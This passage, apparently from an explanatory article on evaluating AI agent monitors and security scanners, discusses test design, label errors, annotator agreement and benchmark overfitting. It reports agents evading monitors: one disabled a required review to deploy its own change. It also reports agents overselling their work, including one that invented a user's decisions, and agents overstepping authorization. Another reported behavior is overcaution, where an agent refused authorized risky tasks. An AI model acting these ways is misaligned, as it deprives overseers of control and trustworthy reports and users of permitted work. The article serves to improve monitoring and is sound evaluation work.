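Prompting agents to misbehave produces plenty of cases, but the instruction is not a reliable label for the transcript. An agent told to sabotage a program may refuse, or try and fail, so someone still has to check what it did. Prompted misbehavior may also look different from the unprompted kind. For example, an agent that cheats unprompted may first write out why the shortcut is acceptable, which an agent told to cheat has no reason to do. A monitor that relies on such reasoning would have different miss rates on the two kinds of transcript. Testers who have both should report recall separately for each.

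### Sessions from real use

Some transcripts record real sessions, in which agents work with actual users and tools and sometimes cause damage. The largest public source of these is *SWE-chat*, a collection of coding-agent sessions from open-source developers. It had about 6,000 sessions and 355,000 tool calls at the time of the paper, and software keeps adding new sessions from public code repositories.

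In 2026, researchers used an AI judge to search 8,600 sessions from SWE-chat and their own work for two kinds of misbehavior. An agent is "overselling" when it gives the user a false impression of how complete or well tested its work is. It commits "monitor evasion" when it weakens a check on its work without permission. The judge found severe overselling in 1.8% of sessions and severe monitor evasion in 1.9%.

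In one case of monitor evasion, a project required a second person to approve any change to its main code. The agent switched off this requirement, added its own change and switched the requirement back on. The project's software then deployed the unreviewed change automatically. In a case of overselling, a tool for asking the user questions was broken and returned sixteen empty answers. The agent made up the user's decisions and saved them in a file that other agents would treat as final.

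The researchers took several steps to avoid false accusations. They had one model turn their description of each behavior into detailed instructions for the judge, and edited the result. They tried the instructions on 100 random sessions, checked severe cases by hand and revised the wording. Another model then argued against every severe finding and could overturn it.

The 2% figures are useful as a sign that these behaviors are neither common nor negligible. As estimates of how often agents misbehave, they have several weaknesses:

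- The checks concentrated on sessions that the judge had flagged as severe, so they provide little information about how many it missed. The researchers found that misleading omissions were especially hard to detect.
- Almost half of the severe cases of monitor evasion came from one user, possibly because that user's instructions contained many explicit rules about code review. An agent can't evade a review that nobody requires.
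- The judge saw only the transcript. Without the rest of the code, it was often unclear how much a skipped test mattered.
- Open-source developers who publish their sessions may use agents differently from, say, a bank's programmers.

Even at this scale, real use produces few unsafe cases. If the rates apply to all 8,600 sessions, there were about 160 severe cases of each behavior, and many of the evasion cases came from very similar sessions.

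### When an AI judge picks the test cases

Test cases for monitors can come from real sessions that an AI judge flags as unsafe. People can read the flagged sessions and remove the judge's false alarms, which leaves realistic cases with good labels. But the test set omits unsafe sessions that the judge missed, which gives an advantage to monitors that resemble the judge.

Suppose that 40 out of 1,000 sessions are unsafe and the judge finds 24 of them. Monitor A uses the same model as the judge and finds the same 24. Monitor B works differently. It finds 14 of those 24, plus the 16 that the judge missed:

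| | Recall on the judge's 24 cases | Recall on all 40 cases |
|---|---|---|
| Monitor A | 100% | 60% |
| Monitor B | 58% | 75% |

The test makes A look perfect and ranks the better monitor last. Tests that use published vulnerabilities have the opposite bias. They can make a tool look bad because programmers have already fixed what it found.

The same thing can happen with generated transcripts. ATBench's filter used a language model to check whether each label matched the agent's behavior. If a danger was too subtle for the model to detect, the filter may have discarded a correctly labeled unsafe transcript before any person saw it.

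The most direct remedy is for people to read a random sample of the sessions that the judge did not flag. In the example, 16 of the 976 unflagged sessions are unsafe, so reading 200 would turn up about three. That is a lot of reading for three cases, but it would show that the judge misses a substantial share of the unsafe sessions. Testers can also find cases without a model, through user complaints, restored backups and incident reports. These sources are also biased, because they contain only damage that someone noticed. Using different model families for the judge and the monitor helps somewhat, but models from different companies can still miss the same cases.

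### How a transcript can give away its label

Safe and unsafe transcripts in a test may differ in ways unrelated to safety. Unsafe ones might be longer because the generator added a scene in which something goes wrong. The agent in them might sound like a film villain. The safe tasks might all be routine office work, while the unsafe ones all involve passwords and bank accounts. A monitor can then score well by using these clues, but it will do worse in real use, where those clues are absent.

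Sometimes the problem arises because the unsafe and safe cases come from different sources. *Can Open-Source Guardrails Really Protect AI Agents?*, a post on Mozilla.ai's blog, reports a test of guardrails against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that an agent will read. The dataset contained only attacks, hidden in emails and tables. For safe cases, the testers added 11,248 harmless chat prompts from another dataset, so the test contained no harmless emails. One guardrail, PIGuard, detected 96% of the attacks in emails with a precision of 79%, and the post concludes that it is a strong defense. But a program that flagged every email and nothing else would get a perfect score on the email test, even though it would be useless in an inbox.

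Artificial clues can also make the danger itself easier to spot. Two of ATBench's published examples, one safe and one unsafe, include tool output with a field named "_injected_instruction". The field does not reveal the label, because it occurs in both examples, but it does identify the attack, and real attackers don't mark their attacks this way.

Testers can check whether style gives away the labels by training a classifier that is too simple to judge safety. Its only inputs are features such as the number of steps, the length of the messages and the punctuation. They train it on some of the transcripts and test it on the rest, keeping transcripts from the same scenario in the same group so that it can't benefit from having trained on that scenario. If half the transcripts are unsafe, guessing is right 50% of the time, so a classifier that is right 80% of the time shows that style gives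 away many of the labels.

Another check is to show the monitor only the user's request, without anything the agent did. If it can still predict which sessions are unsafe, the tasks contain clues to the label. Differences in wording between safe and unsafe sessions need more careful interpretation than differences in length or punctuation, because a word like "delete" may be a legitimate warning sign.

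When these checks find a giveaway, testers can rescore the monitor on only the transcripts the simple classifier got wrong. If recall falls from 90% to 60%, the monitor may have relied on the same clues, although the unsafe behavior in those transcripts might also be harder to detect.

In HINTBench, 400 of the 536 synthetic transcripts are unsafe, so a classifier that labels every transcript unsafe would be right 75% of the time. That is slightly more often than the guardrail AgentDoG-Qwen-7B, which was right 73% of the time.

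A better solution is to avoid giveaways from the start by using near-identical pairs, in which a safe and an unsafe transcript differ only in the fact that determines the label. For example, the invented session with the deleted backup would pair well with the version in which the developer asks for the deletion. Length, tone and topic then give a detector almost no help in telling the two transcripts apart.

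Pairs also allow a stricter score, similar to NIST's discrimination measure, that counts a pair as correct only if the monitor flags the unsafe transcript and passes the safe one. In AutoMonitor-Bench, Gemini 2.5 Flash detected 79% of the specification gaming but also flagged 55% of the harmless responses to the same requests. It therefore judged both halves correctly in at most 45% of the pairs.

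### Choosing the safe transcripts

A false alarm rate depends on which safe transcripts the tester chooses, just as recall depends on the unsafe ones. At least three kinds of safe transcript are worth testing separately:

- In ordinary work, nothing looks dangerous. An agent fixes a spelling mistake or adds up some invoices.
- In borderline work, the agent goes slightly beyond its instructions but does no harm, for example by deleting a temporary file that the user did not mention.
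- In authorized risky work, the agent does something that would be dangerous without permission, such as deleting a database at the user's explicit request.

Anthropic's guardrail had a false alarm rate of 0.4% on its employees' ordinary tool calls. On ATBench, GPT-5.4 detected 87.1% of the unsafe transcripts, but its precision of 68.5% implies that it also flagged about 40% of the safe ones. The two false alarm rates are not directly comparable. Many of ATBench's safe transcripts look alarming because they contain an attack or trap that the agent avoided. Anthropic also counted single tool calls, while ATBench counts whole sessions, which offer several chances for a false alarm.

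Yang, Mi and colleagues (2026), in *AgentBoundary*, separate how dangerous a task looks from whether the agent may do it. Their software starts with a harmful task and produces three variations that use the same tools:

| | Permitted | Forbidden |
|---|---|---|
| Looks routine | Ordinary work | Disguised harmful task |
| Looks risky | Authorized risky work | Openly harmful task |

The researchers used these tasks to test agents, not monitors. GPT-5.5 behaved safely in 99.5% of the disguised harmful tasks but completed only 28.7% of the authorized risky ones. Much of its safety therefore seems to have come from general caution. A monitor could also be overcautious, and a test with only ordinary work and openly harmful tasks would not reveal it. Testers could build a better test by recording agents on all four versions of the tasks and labeling what the agents did.

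Safe transcripts also need to match the unsafe ones in other respects. *Releasing benign trajectories for MonitoringBench* describes 550 safe transcripts made to accompany an existing set of attacks. Claude Opus 4.5 produced both sets on the same 116 tasks, and each task is equally common in both. Without this matching, a monitor might learn that sessions about databases, for example, are usually attacks.

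Finally, someone has to check that the safe transcripts really are safe. Suppose a tester takes 1,000 real sessions and assumes that nothing went wrong in any of them. If 20 contain serious misbehavior, a perfect monitor will flag those 20, and the test will report a false alarm rate of 2%. The better the monitor, the more these mislabeled sessions distort its score, because they make up a larger share of its apparent false alarms. Reading each flagged session before counting it as a false alarm fixes most of this problem and usually takes much less time than reading every session.

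### Stress tests and representative samples

A stress test is a search for cases that a monitor gets wrong. A representative sample is drawn at random from the sessions the monitor will face, so it can be used to estimate how often the monitor will be wrong. Both are useful, but people often read the result of one as if it came from the other.

As with small synthetic programs, failures in a stress test are more informative than successes. If a monitor misses an agent copying passwords to an outside server, its developers learn of a specific weakness, but if it misses nothing, either it is excellent or the testers may not have tried hard enough. In *Attack Policy Selection can Mislead Monitor Evaluators*, Griffin, Makins and colleagues (2026) found that one monitor's measured miss rate ranged from under 1% to 23% depending on how the test cases were produced, so no single figure in that range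 can be taken as its miss rate in real use.

Most published collections are neither stress tests nor representative samples. ATBench deliberately spreads its transcripts across many kinds of danger. This helps show which kinds a monitor handles badly, but it makes the overall score depend on a mix that the researchers chose. The mix can change the score a lot. On AutoMonitor-Bench, DeepSeek-V3 missed 1% of safety violations, 33% of sycophancy and 10% of gaming. If 90% of real misbehavior were safety violations and the rest were split evenly between the other two, its overall miss rate would be about 3%, compared with about 30% if sycophancy made up the 90% instead.

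Testers can adjust for this by weighting each category by how common it is in real use, but they need real sessions to work out the weights. The adjustment also assumes that the test cases in each category are as hard as real ones.

A representative sample avoids these assumptions but takes a lot of work. If 2% of sessions are unsafe, testers need about 5,000 sessions to get 100 unsafe ones, and people would have to read all 5,000 to be sure of finding them. Testers can reduce the reading by checking most of the sessions that look suspicious and a small random share of the rest, then giving each session from the second group more weight. This works as long as the testers know each session's chance of selection, but the estimate depends heavily on the few unsafe sessions found among those that didn't look suspicious.

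Testers should report results from representative samples and stress tests separately. Suppose a monitor detects 90 of 100 unsafe sessions from a representative sample and 150 of 300 cases from a stress test. Pooling the results gives a recall of 60%. With only 100 stress-test cases and the same detection rate on them, the same monitor would have a pooled recall of 70%.

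## Who decides what counts as a vulnerability or an unsafe act

Experts can disagree about the correct answer to a test case even when the whole program fits on one page, as happened with the OWASP Benchmark.

### Two disputes over the OWASP Benchmark

In cross-site scripting, an attacker gets a website to run the attacker's script in another visitor's browser. Some early cases in the benchmark took text from a cookie, a small piece of data that a site stores in the visitor's browser, and put it on the page without making it harmless. OWASP's team labeled these cases safe, reasoning that an attacker would already need a cross-site scripting flaw to change someone else's cookie. Several toolmakers, including those behind Fortify, Burp and Arachni, replied that cookies were a valid route for an attack. The team concluded that both sides had good arguments and removed the cases on August 25,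 2015.

Nobody disagreed about what the code did. They disagreed about what an attacker could do before reaching it, and the code can't settle that.

The other dispute is about code that replaces a visitor's text with a fixed value before the database query. OWASP counts a warning about such a query as a false alarm. Some vendors consider the code a weakness worth reporting, and a later programmer could replace the fixed value with a visitor's input.

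As a compromise, OWASP's scoring program can ignore these weaknesses if a tool lists them separately from exploitable flaws. If the tool mixes the two together, the weaknesses count against it. Two tools with identical findings can therefore get different scores because one sorts its findings better. This rule makes more sense for a team that only has time for urgent problems than for one that wants to clean up its code.

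### Flaws that the code does not show

WebGoat is an OWASP training application in which students practice attacks, and vendors also use it to test their tools. In *Java SAST Benchmarks*, Tristant explains why Sonar, the company behind SonarQube, left some WebGoat lessons out of the list of flaws that a tool should find.

One lesson teaches server-side request forgery, in which an attacker makes a server send a request to an address of the attacker's choice. The student is asked to change an address so that the server fetches a picture of Jerry instead of Tom. The program only compares the student's text with "images/jerry.png" and displays the picture if they match, so it contains no request forgery. A tool that reports none is right, even though the lesson's title suggests that the tool missed one. According to Tristant, 11 of the 28 lessons are either faked in this way or depend on business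 logic, the rules of a particular application.

Tristant's example of business logic comes from the OWASP Benchmark. A program takes whatever the visitor types and stores it in a session variable called "userid". If the site uses that variable to decide who is logged in, visitors can impersonate one another. If the variable were called "lang" and held the visitor's preferred language, the same code would probably be harmless. A tool that only traces data would have to flag both programs or neither.

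Sonar therefore excluded about 7% of the OWASP Benchmark's cases from its own scoring. Tristant's reasons are plausible, but Sonar was changing the answers to a test of its own product. The exclusion could also hide a difference between tools, since a scanner built on a language model might guess from the name "userid" that the value matters.

### An agent's action is unsafe relative to a policy

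Labels for agents depend even more on facts outside the action, such as whether the developer asked the agent to delete the backup. Annotators therefore need a written policy that defines, among other things, what a vague request permits and whether a harmless overstep counts as unsafe.

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization*, give the example of Emily, who asks an agent to suggest which emails she could archive or delete. The agent makes a list but also archives several threads and deletes some emails on its own. Emily checks and finds she has lost nothing important. The session is safe under a policy about harm but unsafe under a policy about permission.

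The AuthorizationBench benchmark defines violations by what the user has permitted. Each task has a contract with the user's instruction, the criteria for completing it and a list of actions the instruction does not authorize. Agents took at least one listed action in 19.2% of 6,864 runs. Of these violations, 36.6% came from tasks in which the listed action did no direct harm to safety or privacy. Annotators who defined violations by harm would call those transcripts safe, so a monitor that flagged them would appear to raise false alarms.

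The contract makes labeling easier, because the annotator only has to decide whether a listed action took place. On a sample of 100 transcripts, a human annotator and an AI judge agreed 97% of the time. However, an agent can also overstep in a way the list doesn't cover. The transcript is still labeled safe, so a monitor that correctly flags the problem is counted as raising a false alarm. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their measure misses such actions.

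Testers could instead write the limits into the user's request, but that changes what the agent does. Qu and colleagues ran Claude Code on pairs of tasks that were identical except for a paragraph stating what the user had authorized. The agent overstepped in none of the tasks with the paragraph and in 17.1% of those without it. Since real users rarely list everything that is off limits, it is better to give the annotators the detailed policy and the agent an ordinary request.

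Testers also have to decide whether to give the monitor the policy. *UniGuard* (2026) describes two benchmarks, PolicyGuardBench and DynaBench, that supply a rule with each example and ask the monitor whether the behavior breaks it. A monitor that isn't given the rule has to guess it, so some of its errors will be differences of opinion between its developers and the people who wrote the labels.

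### How often annotators agree

One test of a policy is whether different people reach the same labels with it. *AURA-Eval* (Shang, Androna and colleagues, 2026) had three people label an agent's next step in risky situations, with separate questions about whether the action was safe, what kind of response it was and how well the agent had recognized the risk. *LPS-BENCH* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2026) gave two annotators whole transcripts and safety criteria written for each case. In *ForesightSafety-SAGE* (2026), pairs of annotators judged whether an agent had respected the stated limits throughout a session.

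| Source | Question | Agreement between annotators |
|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | Safe, unsafe or failed to run? | 97.2% |
| Shang and colleagues | Is the action safe? | 88.9% |
| *ForesightSafety-SAGE* | Is the session safe? | 80.0% |
| Shang and colleagues | Which of six kinds of response is it? | 78.4% |
| Shang and colleagues | Which of four levels of risk recognition did the agent show? | 63.8% |

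The criteria for each case may explain the high agreement in LPS-BENCH, although its cases may also have been clearer. Either way, agreement shows only that people applied a policy consistently. OWASP's team, for example, could have labeled every cookie case the same way and still been wrong about attackers.

Agreement by percentage can also look better than it is. Suppose two annotators each call 90% of transcripts safe without reading them. They will agree on 82% by chance (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

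kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If the two agree on 91% of the transcripts, kappa is (0.91 − 0.82) / 0.18 = 0.5, halfway between chance and perfect agreement. Qu and colleagues had a sample of 50 runs labeled again and got a kappa of 0.73.

People agree less about why a session is unsafe. Li and colleagues asked three graduate students to classify 50 unsafe transcripts from ATBench, the collection of 1,000 generated transcripts. The students' answers matched the final labels 84.7% of the time on both the source of the risk and the kind of harm, but 67.3% of the time on the failure mode, meaning what the agent did wrong. A monitor that matched 70% of the failure-mode labels would do about as well as a person. The best detector in the study matched only 16.5%, so ambiguous labels explain only a small part of its errors.

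AI annotators disagree too. Oesterling, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability*, took chatbot answers about drugs and weapons from BeaverTails, a widely used safety dataset, and had five language models label them. Each pair of models gave conflicting labels to 10% to 20% of the answers. The models were fairly old and small, and newer ones may agree more often. But the dataset came without detailed guidelines, so even a better model would have no way to tell which policy was intended.

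Oesterling and colleagues distinguish three causes of disagreement, with examples from 350 chatbot conversations that 123 people had each rated:

- Some raters misunderstood the task. They marked a conversation unsafe because the user had written something harmful, although the question was about the chatbot's response.
- The policy was ambiguous. It did not make clear, for example, whether a chatbot that changes the subject has responded safely to a harmful remark.
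- Raters had different values. Millennials were more likely than older raters to object when a chatbot reacted warmly to a claim that the Earth is flat and then moved on.

Better training would fix misunderstandings, and a clearer policy would fix ambiguity. When labelers disagree because their values differ, someone has to decide whose view the label should represent. A majority vote produces a label in all three situations but hides why the labelers disagreed.

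Sometimes the voters are AI models. *AgentDoG* (2026) describes a procedure where four models label each transcript and people decide only the ties. If three of the models mislabel a session in the same way, their wrong label counts as correct.

### What is lost when disputed cases are dropped

Many testers remove the cases people can't agree on, as OWASP did with the cookie cases. This may have little effect on the score. Chen and colleagues left out 6 disputed transcripts of 216 when they checked their AI judge, which matched the annotators on 202 of the other 210, or 96.2%. If it had been wrong on all six, its score would still have been 93.5%.

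Shang and colleagues compared the verdicts of a panel of five AI judges with human labels. The two matched 76.5% of the time overall, but 97.7% of the time when all five judges agreed. Almost any competent judge would look excellent on a test limited to cases on which everyone agrees.

Leaving out disputed cases would also hide differences between monitors. Suppose a test has 80 clear cases and 20 disputed ones, and the testers later settle the disputed ones by asking the users what they had meant to allow. Monitors A and B each get 78 of the clear cases right. A gets 16 of the disputed cases right and B gets 8, so A scores 94% and B scores 86%. Without the disputed cases, both score 97.5%.

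Dropping disputed cases is especially harmful when the dispute is about permission, because misjudged consent caused most of the misses that Anthropic examined in its own guardrail. Long sessions are also more likely to be dropped. In *TRAJDEBUG*, Qi, Yin and colleagues (2026) asked three annotators to find the step that caused an agent to fail, and kept a label only if two of them agreed. They got a usable label for 98.2% of customer-service sessions, which averaged about 29 steps, but for 91.9% of coding sessions, which averaged about 120.

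A good argument for dropping cases that nobody can settle is that scoring them adds noise. In ForesightSafety-SAGE, the AI judge agreed with 78.1% of the individual human labels overall, and with 85.2% on the transcripts where both annotators agreed. When the annotators disagreed about whether a transcript was safe, the judge matched exactly one of them whatever it answered. The disputed transcripts therefore pulled its average toward 50% without providing any information about the judge.

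A better approach is to settle the cases that can be settled and report the hard ones separately. In *Safe, or Simply Incapable?* (2026), a study of agents that operate phones, two experts flagged uncertain cases for a third to decide, and the results list borderline cases separately. Only 40 cases were borderline, so the 95% confidence interval for kappa was wide, from 0.57 to 0.91. Lim and Neo had their AI judge mark a verdict as a "tough call" when the agent's action was close to the limit of what the user had authorized. Readers can then compare agents with those verdicts included or excluded.

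### Ground truth pooled from the tools' own findings

Testers can build a list of the flaws in a large real program by running several tools, checking their warnings and combining the confirmed flaws. This method, called pooling, can overstate a tool's recall because the list omits any flaw that every tool missed. If testers ran only one tool, its measured recall would always be 100%. Running more tools makes such omissions less likely.

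*Benchmarking Endor Labs AI SAST* (Johnson and Durieux, 2026) describes a pooled test in which Endor Labs, a security vendor, compared its scanner with four rule-based tools and two general-purpose language models on eight open-source projects. The company's researchers confirmed the tools' findings, merged duplicates by hand and added flaws they found by reading the code. Endor's scanner found 192 flaws and had the highest recall, 43.5%.

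Johnson (2026), in *Everyone Wins Their Own Benchmark*, reports that every tool in the test had missed 43% of the known flaws. Those flaws were on the list only because of the manual review. Their effect on the scores is large. If 192 flaws are 43.5% of the list, it has about 440 entries, and the tools together found about 250 of them. Measured against those 250, Endor's recall would have been about 76%. (Endor scored each tool only on the languages it supports, so this estimate assumes that its own scanner supports all of them.)

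The list also depends on which tools take part. No other tool found 63 of the 192 flaws that Endor's scanner reported. If Endor had left its product out, the reviewers might have missed some of these, which would have raised every other tool's recall. When a tool is tested later, any new flaws it finds will look like false alarms until someone checks them.

Johnson admits that flaws missed by both the tools and the reviewers remain unknown. Testers can estimate how many there are if the reviewers search without seeing the tools' output. Suppose the reviewers find 100 flaws, 40 of which the tools also found. The tools' combined recall is then roughly 40%, and if the tools found 200 flaws in all, the program probably has about 500. This assumes that the flaws the reviewers find are no easier for tools to detect than the rest. In practice, obvious flaws are easier for both reviewers and tools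 to find, so the real recall is probably lower and the real number of flaws higher.

Testers can pool the flags from several agent monitors in the same way, but people still need to read some of the sessions that no monitor flagged, as they do with a single AI judge.

### Wrong labels matter most when unsafe acts are rare

Even careful annotators make mistakes, and a few mistakes can badly distort an estimate of recall. Suppose 20 of 1,000 transcripts are unsafe. The annotators label all 20 correctly, but they also mislabel 2% of the 980 safe transcripts, or about 20, as unsafe. A perfect monitor would flag only the 20 unsafe transcripts, but about 40 are labeled unsafe, so its measured recall would be about 50%.

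In general, if *b* is the base rate, the share of transcripts that are really unsafe, and *e* is the share of safe transcripts that annotators wrongly call unsafe, a perfect monitor's apparent recall is

*b* / (*b* + (1 − *b*)*e*)

With *e* at 2%, the result depends heavily on the base rate:

| Really unsafe | Apparent recall of a perfect monitor |
|---|---|
| 50% | 98% |
| 10% | 85% |
| 2% | 51% |
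| 0.2% | 9% |

A worse monitor could score higher on this test by making the same mistakes as the annotators. It would flag all 40 transcripts and appear perfect, although half its flags would be wrong. The monitor and the annotators could easily make the same mistakes if they used the same language model.

When annotators wrongly mark unsafe transcripts as safe, a perfect monitor's correct alarms on those transcripts are counted as false alarms, but its recall doesn't fall. The same happens when testers assume that a set of real sessions is safe.

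Errors of this size have little effect on the results of a test like ATBench, where about half the transcripts are unsafe. If Li and colleagues had not corrected its five wrong safe/unsafe labels, a perfect monitor's measured recall would have dropped by less than one percentage point. The same annotators would have to be far more accurate to produce an equally good test from real sessions, of which 2% or fewer are unsafe.

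When unsafe labels are rare, checking them takes little work. In the example, a second person has to reread only 40 transcripts to find the 20 wrong labels. That person should reread all 40 without knowing what the monitor decided. If testers recheck only the monitor's apparent misses, changing a label from unsafe to safe can only raise the monitor's recall, and labels that are wrong in its favor stay uncorrected.

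Label errors also matter more as detectors improve, because good detectors make few errors themselves. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) examined ImageNet-Hard, an image-recognition test made of pictures that earlier models tended to get wrong. For the five most accurate models, 42% to 48% of the apparent errors were on images whose labels the researchers' checks had flagged as wrong. A stress test for agent monitors could have the same problem if its makers collect sessions where monitors disagree with the label, since a wrong label can cause the disagreement.

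### What counts as a hit

Even with perfect labels, testers need a matching rule for what counts as a hit, just as they do for real vulnerabilities. An agent session may have dozens of steps and several things wrong with it. These are some of the ways a monitor could flag the invented session with the deleted backup:

| Step flagged | Reason given | Any flag counts | Step must match | Step and reason must match |
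|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion of the temporary files | Deletes files | Hit | Miss | Miss |
| Deletion of the backup | Leaks customer data | Hit | Hit | Miss |
| Deletion of the backup | Deletes a file without permission | Hit | Hit | Hit |

The flag in the top row is a false alarm about a harmless action in an unsafe session. ATBench would count it as a hit because its safe/unsafe labels apply to whole transcripts, not individual steps. GPT-5.4 detected 87.1% of ATBench's unsafe transcripts. When the researchers asked it to classify all of the unsafe transcripts, it named the right source of risk for 33.6% and the right failure mode for 13.5%. If a hit had required the right failure mode, GPT-5.4's recall would have been at most 13.5%.

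That rule would be too strict, because the graduate students matched only about two-thirds of the failure-mode labels. ATBench also allows just one label of each kind, so a monitor that names a real but secondary problem is marked wrong. Yang and colleagues had a similar problem with scales in AgentBoundary. Their annotators gave identical scores 91.5% of the time for the riskiness of tool calls, but only 49.6% of the time for the agent's helpfulness. Accepting scores one point apart on the four-point scale raised agreement on helpfulness to 68.2%.

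Requiring a detector to identify the exact step can be just as harsh. Qi and colleagues studied failed tasks, not unsafe actions, but matching a detector's answer to a labeled step poses the same problem. In 50 failed sessions, annotators found 381 errors, almost eight per session, but only one per session counted as the cause of the failure. The agents later repaired 205 of the other 331. A detector that pointed to any of those 331 real errors would get no credit. Under this rule, the best general-purpose models located the critical step in only 17.4% of the long coding sessions, and the researchers' own system located it in 24.4%.

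A detector can look too good if its reasons are scored only when its flags are correct. *EMBGuard* (2026) tests a guardrail for robots and similar agents, and scores the type of risk only on steps that the guardrail has flagged as risky. Suppose a guardrail flags 20 of 100 dangerous steps and gives the right type of risk for 18. Its accuracy on the type of risk is 90%, but it has correctly identified the risk in only 18% of the dangerous steps.

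The right rule depends on what happens after a flag. If a person will read the whole session, a flag near the deletion is probably enough, even if the stated reason is vague. A guardrail has to act before the file is gone, so a flag on the step after the deletion should count as a miss. It also has to block the right action. If it blocks the deletion of the temporary files but then allows the deletion of the backup, it has made two errors, yet a test that accepts any flag in the session would record a success.

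## Tuning to the test and test data that leaks into training

A test can overstate how well a detector works if the developers used the same cases to build it, even when the cases are realistic, the labels are correct and the matching rule is sensible.

### How a score can rise without better detection

The most direct way to tune a tool to a benchmark is to write rules for known test cases. OWASP publishes the right answer for every case in its benchmark, so a developer can look up each flaw the tool missed and add a rule that catches it. The rule may describe a real kind of flaw, or only a quirk of the test programs.

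Developers can also try several thresholds on the test cases and keep the best one. The threshold is the suspicion score above which a detector raises a flag. *GuardNet* (Neves, Cruz Filho and colleagues, 2026) describes a small detector of attacks on language models. Its F1 on 50 test prompts was 77% at a threshold of 0.5 and 92% at 0.65, the best threshold for those prompts. Part of this gain would probably carry over to new prompts, since there is nothing special about 0.5. But a threshold chosen to suit 50 prompts will usually suit the next 50 less well, and Neves and colleagues warn against tuning on the final test.

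Reporting only the best of many versions has a similar effect. Suppose a developer builds 20 versions of a monitor, each of which would catch 80% of unsafe actions in the long run, and tests them all on the same 50 unsafe cases. By luck alone, the best version will catch about 45 of the 50, for a recall of 90%. This assumes the versions make unrelated errors. Real versions share many errors, which makes the effect smaller. Neves and colleagues compared at least eight versions on their 50 prompts. Their error rates imply that the set had 20 attacks and 30 harmless prompts, and that the winning version made three errors, two fewer than the runners-up.

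Finally, a model's training data may contain the test cases or close copies of them. This leakage is often accidental, because language models train on huge amounts of web text that can include published benchmarks. Even a private test set can overlap with public data. For example, a language model wrote the 50 GuardNet prompts, and Neves and colleagues acknowledge that it may have reproduced well-known attacks.

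### The FindBugs security plugin

Find Security Bugs is a plugin that adds rules for security flaws to FindBugs, a free static analysis tool for Java. OWASP's benchmark scores tools by subtracting the false alarm rate from recall, so a tool that flags everything gets zero. According to the security company Secodis, the plugin's score rose from 11.65% in version 1.4.0 to 39.1% in version 1.4.6, when commercial tools averaged 23%. Secodis concludes that the plugin's developers tuned it to the benchmark. OWASP published results for several versions to show readers the improvements between them.

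Both descriptions could be right. GoSecure, a company that supports the plugin, reported that the plugin found 96% of the flaws in the benchmark but had a higher false alarm rate than four of six commercial tools. If this was the version that scored 39.1%, it flagged about 57% of the harmless cases. Developers who had copied the published answers would have avoided those false alarms, so the gain probably came from more general rules. GoSecure also credits a contributor with improving how the plugin traces data. But these results don't show that the new rules find more flaws in ordinary programs.

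The way to find out is to run both versions on cases that the developers had not seen. These invented scores show what to look for:

| | Public test | Unseen cases |
|---|---|---|
| Old version | 12% | 8% |
| New version, if detection improved | 39% | 25% |
| New version, if it only fits the test | 39% | 9% |

A lower score on the unseen cases proves little by itself, because those cases may be harder. The more important evidence is whether the score on them also rises from one version to the next. Li and colleagues found that the plugin detected 17 of 165 real vulnerabilities, but without a result for an older version, we can't tell how much the plugin had improved.

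### How Sonar used the same benchmark

SonarSource's *Takeaways from building a SAST product* describes how the company used the OWASP Benchmark while building a new analyzer for injection flaws, starting in 2018. On the 1,572 relevant cases, the first version found 27% of the flaws and had a false alarm rate of 21%. After studying the errors, the developers made the analyzer track values stored in arrays, collections and object fields, and added more entry points for untrusted data and more of the standard functions that make it safe. The analyzer then found 74% of the flaws, with a false alarm rate of 30%. Its benchmark score, the difference between the two rates, rose from 6 to 44.

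Most of these changes should also help with other programs, since ordinary Java code stores values in arrays too, so this is a good use of a public suite. But the developers had studied the cases, so the 74% measures their progress and doesn't estimate recall on new code.

SonarSource then discarded 372 cases that it considered unrealistic. In some, the vulnerable code could never run. In others, the program created a file object from a visitor's text but did not read or write the file. On the remaining 1,200 cases, the analyzer had a recall of 85% and a false alarm rate of 1%, for a score of 84. SonarSource does not separate the effect of the exclusions from any further work on the analyzer. But the benchmark includes code that can never run in order to trigger false alarms, so removing it must explain part of the drop in the false alarm rate from 30% to 1%.

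In 2023 a user ran a newer version on the whole benchmark and got a score of about 46. That result is also flawed, because it counted places that the tool only suggests a person should review and treated every SQL injection case as flagged, including the harmless ones.

SonarSource also wrote that a score of 100 would be "completely wrong", because the analyzer would have to agree with labels that the company considers mistaken. Another vendor, Fluid Attacks, reports a perfect score in its *OWASP Benchmark results*, with 100% recall and no false alarms. The benchmark can't measure any further improvement in a scanner with that score.

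For more realistic examples, SonarSource used open-source programs as they were just before a security fix. But once developers have used these examples to build an analyzer, the examples are no longer unseen either. Gigleux explains in *Enhancing SAST Detection* that the company later decided to track its progress with public benchmarks. Any suite that developers consult after each change is development data, even if its makers intended it for something else.

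### Ten guardrails on public and new prompts

Young (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, tested ten guardrails that screen prompts sent to a language model. Of the 1,445 prompts, 1,300 came from public datasets and 145 were new. Qwen3Guard-8B, made by Alibaba, judged 91.0% of the public prompts correctly but only 33.8% of the new ones, a fall of 57.2 percentage points. All ten guardrails did worse on the new prompts, though by very different amounts:

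| Guardrail | Correct on public prompts | Correct on new prompts | Harmless prompts correctly passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 91.0% | 33.8% | 91.2% |
| LlamaGuard-3-8B | 51.1% | 24.8% | 97.3% |
| LlamaGuard-3-1B | 60.9% | 51.0% | 64.1% |
| Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B | 56.2% | 49.7% | 65.7% |

Young suggests that the guardrails' training data may have contained the public prompts, but acknowledges that the results can't prove it.

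Some of the gaps arise because the two sets have different shares of harmless prompts. About 38% of the public prompts are harmless, compared with 7% of the new ones, which lowers the accuracy on the new set of any guardrail that rarely flags anything. Across all the prompts, LlamaGuard-3-8B passed 97.3% of the harmless ones and caught 21.8% of the harmful ones. If it had those rates on both sets, it would be right about 51% of the time on the public prompts and 27% on the new ones, so the mix explains nearly all of its fall in accuracy. The same calculation for Qwen3Guard predicts a fall of only 3 percentage points, but its recall fell from about 90% on the harmful public prompts to somewhere between 29% and 36% on the harmful new ones.

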